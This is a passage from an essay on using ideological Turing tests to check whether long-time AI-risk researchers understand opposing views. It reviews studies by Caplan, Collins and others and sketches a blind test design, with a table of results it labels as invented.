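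These cases don't show how ten or twenty years of conceptual alignment work affects someone's judgment. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed without Yudkowsky's years of study and gave reasons that anyone can read, so their cases can't confirm the tacit knowledge he claims. Turner and Garfinkel are better cases of immersion, and both became more doubtful of the standard arguments, but each had spent only a few years on them. A closer test would be someone who had publicly expected doom for fifteen years, then came to think it unlikely and named the evidence that changed their mind. Nobody described here has done this, or gone from unworried to alarmed after fifteen years of studying the arguments.

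## Testing whether veterans understand the opposing view

Late reversals are too rare to show whether most veterans have insight, but anyone can ask a veteran to state the opposing case. A veteran who has weighed that case for years should be able to state it in terms its supporters would accept. One who has spent those years collecting reasons to dismiss it may produce a caricature.

### Caplan's challenge

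The economist Bryan Caplan (2011) proposed the ideological Turing test in reply to Paul Krugman, who had said that liberal economists can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't explain what liberals think. In Alan Turing's test, a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Caplan replaced the machine with a person pretending to hold the opposing political view. He would join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science, and liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, and whoever fooled more voters would win. Even a perfect imitator would get about a sixth of the votes, because voters would have to guess among six people.

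Caplan offered to bet on himself, but Krugman never accepted. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Caplan adds that a fair contest compares people in the same field, since an economist who can't explain a libertarian philosopher's system may just never have studied it. He also makes the bolder claim that a position is more likely to be correct if nearly everyone who learns to explain it ends up agreeing with it. Applying this to AI risk arguments is risky, because people who already find an argument persuasive are more likely to learn it.

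### Talking like a physicist

The sociologist Harry Collins arrived at a similar test after spending a long time among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* reports that he came to realise he could essentially pass as a physicist. He and his colleague Robert Evans call this interactional expertise, fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to carry it out. They proposed testing it by having a real expert question a group that includes the sociologist. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on a later project, Collins could pass the test.

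This bears on the knowledge that alignment veterans say they can't write down. Collins and Evans hold that people can pick up much of a group's tacit knowledge through long conversation with its members. Suppose an optimist spent a year talking with MIRI's researchers and could then pass as one of them, but still disagreed with them. She would have learned whatever part of their knowledge shows in how they argue. Yudkowsky could reply that he meant the ability to find new difficulties, which is closer to doing physics than to talking about it.

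Collins's formal version, the Imitation Game, has three players. The judge belongs to the group being imitated and writes the questions. Another member answers sincerely, and a pretender answers as if he belonged. The judge then guesses which is which and rates her confidence from 1 to 4. Guesses rated 1 or 2 count as "don't know".

Identification ratio = (right − wrong) ÷ (right + wrong + don't know)

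Pass rate = 1 − identification ratio

If 100 judgments include 50 right, 20 wrong and 30 unsure, the ratio is 0.3 and the pass rate is 70%. A pass rate of 100% means judges were wrong as often as right, as they would be if guessing, so a 70% pass rate doesn't mean 70% of pretenders fooled the judge.

Evans, Collins and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Imitation Game as a method for comparative research*, used the game to study religion at universities in seven European countries. Non-religious students pretended to be active Christians. On each visit, a first round of games produced questions and sincere answers. Between 165 and 241 new pretenders then answered the same questions, and new Christian judges compared the pretenders' answers with the sincere ones.

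| City | Pass rate, first visit | Pass rate, second visit |
|---|---|---|
| Palermo | 99% | No second visit |
| Wrocław | 93% | No second visit |
| Budapest | 84% | 59% |
| Cardiff | 74% | 61% |
| Helsinki | 65% | 64% |
| Trondheim | 57% | 38% |
| Rotterdam | 24% | 17% |

The researchers had predicted high rates in Italy and Poland, where even people without faith hear a great deal about Catholicism. They had not expected such low rates in Rotterdam. Their after-the-fact explanation is that many of the Christian students came from strict Protestant communities with their own schools, newspaper and political party, so other students seldom talked to them.

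The game largely measures who talks to whom. That presumably explains why Palermo's students passed and Rotterdam's failed, rather than unusual open-mindedness in one city or hardened views in the other. An AI veteran's score would also depend partly on his contacts, so a test of entrenchment has to compare him with people who have had similar contact with the other side. The 25-point drop in Budapest also shows how much a pass rate can change between visits, even with about 200 pretenders each time.

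### Democrats, vegans and vaccine refusers

Tests on political and moral views have given mixed results, partly because some were much easier to pass than others. In *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols asked 902 Americans to write at least 100 words explaining why they were Republicans or why they were Democrats. Half, chosen at random, had to write as supporters of the party they opposed. Another 746 people then guessed which statements were real, and both writers and readers could earn bonuses for doing well. The readers did no better than chance, even with statements from their own party. Strong partisans wrote imitations as convincing as those of moderates, and writers could not predict how well their own would do.

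This could mean that the two parties understand each other well, or that 100 words are too few to reveal a misunderstanding. A computer model got about 70% right, so the fakes did differ from the real statements in ways the readers missed. A commenter pointed out that readers couldn't ask questions, which Turing's test requires. Collins's own experience is also a reason not to read too much into such a result. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) reports that his early games failed to show that women were better than men at spotting men who pretended to be women. With a later, less noisy design, both sexes could spot pretenders more often than chance.

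Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, recruited 600 people in Britain who were for or against Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines or veganism, and asked each for three reasons on each side. Another 1,200 people, who didn't know who had written the reasons, rated how strongly they agreed with them instead of guessing which were genuine. A reason written by an opponent of a view passed if a rater who held the view agreed with it at least as much as such raters agreed, on average, with reasons written by their own side. About 54% of opponents' reasons passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism.

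These figures depend heavily on how the researchers defined a pass. Non-vegans rated their own side's reasons only 4.49 out of 7. The researchers rounded this to 4, so a vegan's imitation passed if a non-vegan neither agreed nor disagreed with it. When they required clear agreement, the vegans' pass rate fell from 71% to 32%. The researchers also removed insults before anyone rated the reasons, so when one writer described vaccine refusers as idiots who think they will become magnetic, the raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic". This kept the raters blind but removed some of the best evidence of contempt.

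Brand and colleagues predicted that people who often read about a topic, or discussed it with opponents, would be more likely to pass, but they found no sign of this. On veganism, under the stricter definition, such people did worse, though vegans probably read and talk about veganism more than others do, and the readers judging vegans were also harder to convince. Yeomans (2022), in *The straw man effect*, found something similar when he paid partisans to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare. They imitated their opponents poorly, and politically sophisticated people were better at describing their own side's arguments but no better at describing the other side's.

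Neither group of participants had studied a subject full time for fifteen years, but both studies are evidence against assuming that veterans understand their critics just because they have spent so long on the question.

### What people have tried on AI risk

Attempts to test this on AI risk have so far been public exercises. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, argued Robin Hanson's side in one episode before debating Hanson himself in July 2024. This is a good way to prepare, and few debaters do it in public. But every listener knew that Shapira was imitating Hanson, and no panel of people who share Hanson's view had to tell the two apart. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira writes that the debate brought out some of their disagreements. Shapira put the chance of doom at about 50%, and Hanson put it below 1%.

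*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a fictional dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia, both written by the same person. Simplicia argues that if a network trained on a small mathematical problem learns a method that also works on new cases, this is some evidence that good behaviour in training can carry over too. Doomimir calls the result cute and unsurprising. A reader might find both characters convincing, but to judge whether the writer understands both views, the reader would need to know what real pessimists and optimists thought of the lines written for their side.

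At a conference in Berkeley in June 2026, Shapira defended his view against a series of challengers while the audience voted on when to replace each one (Shapira, 2026, *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*). The votes didn't measure whether anyone understood the opposing view.

A public exercise tests understanding when judges who hold the imitated view compare imitations with sincere answers without knowing who wrote which. When people posted their attempts at Caplan's challenge on Econlib (2011) under their own names, a commenter objected that everyone already knew the writers' politics, which would bias the judging. LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests* lists results from a test on vegetarianism and a report on a trial run, but nobody seems to have published a blind, scored test on AI risk. The forecasters who argued for eight weeks knew whom they were talking to, so their exchanges were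 not a blind test.

A 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo suggests what such a test might find. Yudkowsky said that people who think alignment shouldn't be that hard often have a particular plan in mind and don't realise that one of its steps is very difficult. Ngo replied that he had no particular plan. He was unsure how hard the problem would be, and thought the evidence of the past decade pointed towards it being easier. If Yudkowsky had imitated an optimist by defending a plan, someone like Ngo might have noticed the imitation at once.

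### A test with forty veterans

Organisers could recruit 20 pessimists and 20 optimists who have worked on AI or its risks for at least ten years. Each would write two answers, in random order, on whether people could keep a superintelligence under control, one giving their own view and one imitating the opposing side. They would then answer two further unseen questions set by members of the side they were speaking for. For example, an optimist might ask what we should conclude from language models following everyday instructions sensibly, and a pessimist might ask why a model's good behaviour in tests should reassure anyone.

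The organisers would pair each pessimist's imitation with a sincere answer from an optimist. Twenty other optimists would read ten pairs each and say which answer was the imitation, so every pair would get ten judgments. Pessimists would judge the optimists' imitations in the same way. If judges spot 50% of the imitations, they can't tell imitations from sincere answers.

Interpreting the scores would require two comparison groups. Twenty newcomers on each side, all in their first year, would also write imitations, to show whether long immersion makes a difference. So would some people who had read almost nothing about AI risk. If judges couldn't spot even their imitations, the test would be too easy. The table gives invented results.

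| Imitations that judges spot | Veterans | Newcomers | People who have read almost nothing | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 55% | 75% | 95% | Favours insight |
| Pattern B | 80% | 60% | 95% | Favours entrenchment |
| Pattern C | 75% | 75% | 95% | Immersion made little difference |
| Pattern D | 50% | 50% | 50% | The test is too easy |

Twenty writers are enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. If writers' true rates differ by about 20 percentage points, each group's average would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The 20-point gaps in patterns A and B would then be distinguishable from chance, but a 10-point gap wouldn't. With only one judgment per pair, the margin would be about 22 points. *Who are you?* (2026) illustrates how uncertain the result of a small trial can be. Its questioners tried to tell a particular person from an impersonator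 and succeeded in 17 of 30 games, so their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 73%.

Results for individuals would be rougher still. Suppose a writer fails if at least eight of ten judges spot his imitation. A perfect imitator would fail about 5% of the time by chance, and a writer whom each judge had an 80% chance of spotting would pass about a third of the time. A result should therefore only moderately change the mind of an outsider who thought a veteran equally likely to have insight or to be entrenched. If 90% of veterans with insight and 60% of entrenched ones would pass, a pass should raise her probability of insight from 50% to 60%, and a failure should lower it to 20%.

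Pattern B could also appear without anyone's understanding getting worse. Newcomers who understand the rival view best may come to accept it and change sides, leaving behind veterans who never understood it. Giving the newcomers the same kind of test five years later, including those who had left or switched sides, would separate the two explanations. Pattern A needs a check too, because newcomers may give themselves away by writing less expertly. Judges from the newcomers' own side should therefore read their sincere answers as well, to see whether those also look fake.

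### Passing without being right

A good astronomer could probably learn to pass as an astrologer, but this would not be evidence for astrology or for her other opinions. Similarly, if LeCun passed as a pessimist, critics could no longer say that he had never understood the argument, but he might still be wrong to reject it. Passing also does not demonstrate practical skill. Collins could talk like a gravitational wave physicist without being able to do a physicist's work, and a pessimist might pass as an engineer without being able to train a network.

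A veteran may also fail because the other side has no single view. Some optimists think superintelligence is a long way off, while others expect it soon and trust ordinary engineering to keep it safe. A pessimist who imitates the first group may not convince a judge from the second. Organisers could reduce the problem by specifying which position each writer must defend. They should also report how often judges mistook sincere answers for imitations, since a high rate would suggest that members of the group don't recognise one another either.

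Pessimists might have an unfair advantage over optimists on such a test. CORDIS reports that blind people were better at pretending to be sighted than sighted people were at pretending to be blind, because blind people spend their lives talking with the sighted. Likewise, people who fear AI have heard the usual arguments against worrying many times, whereas Field found that many AI researchers barely know the idea of instrumental convergence. But Brand and colleagues found no clear advantage for minorities such as vegans. Collins's team expected black people in South Africa to understand white culture better than white people understood black culture, because of what others had written about America, but found the opposite. Comparing veterans with newcomers on the same side avoids much of this problem.

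Judges may also rely on poor clues. *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* describes tests of this kind that a blogger ran between Christians and atheists. One Catholic passed easily as an atheist because many atheist judges assumed that no Christian would like a particular webcomic. Christians also did better overall at first, because the blogger had given the atheists dull questions with easily guessed answers. In a test about AI risk, a judge might recognise a well-known writer's style or take LessWrong jargon as proof of sincerity. Asking judges for their reasons, as Collins's team does, would show how many had responded to the argument itself.

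The exercise may change the people who take it. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, had 203 people defend either their own position or the opposite one, in writing or in debate. Arguing the opposite side reduced hostility and moved opinions closer together. These effects would be welcome in the AI dispute, but organisers should record each veteran's estimate of the risk before and after the test.

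Mastroianni and colleagues collected their statements in 2019, before people could easily get a chatbot to write one. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that language models can now pass for people in general conversation, and *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025) describes training a fairly small model to imitate partisan comments on Reddit. A veteran working at home could have a model write his imitation, so he would need to take the test under supervision and without internet access. Organisers could also openly enter a model's imitations for comparison. If judges spotted veterans' imitations more often than the model's, the veterans would have conveyed the other side's case less convincingly than a program trained largely on public writing.
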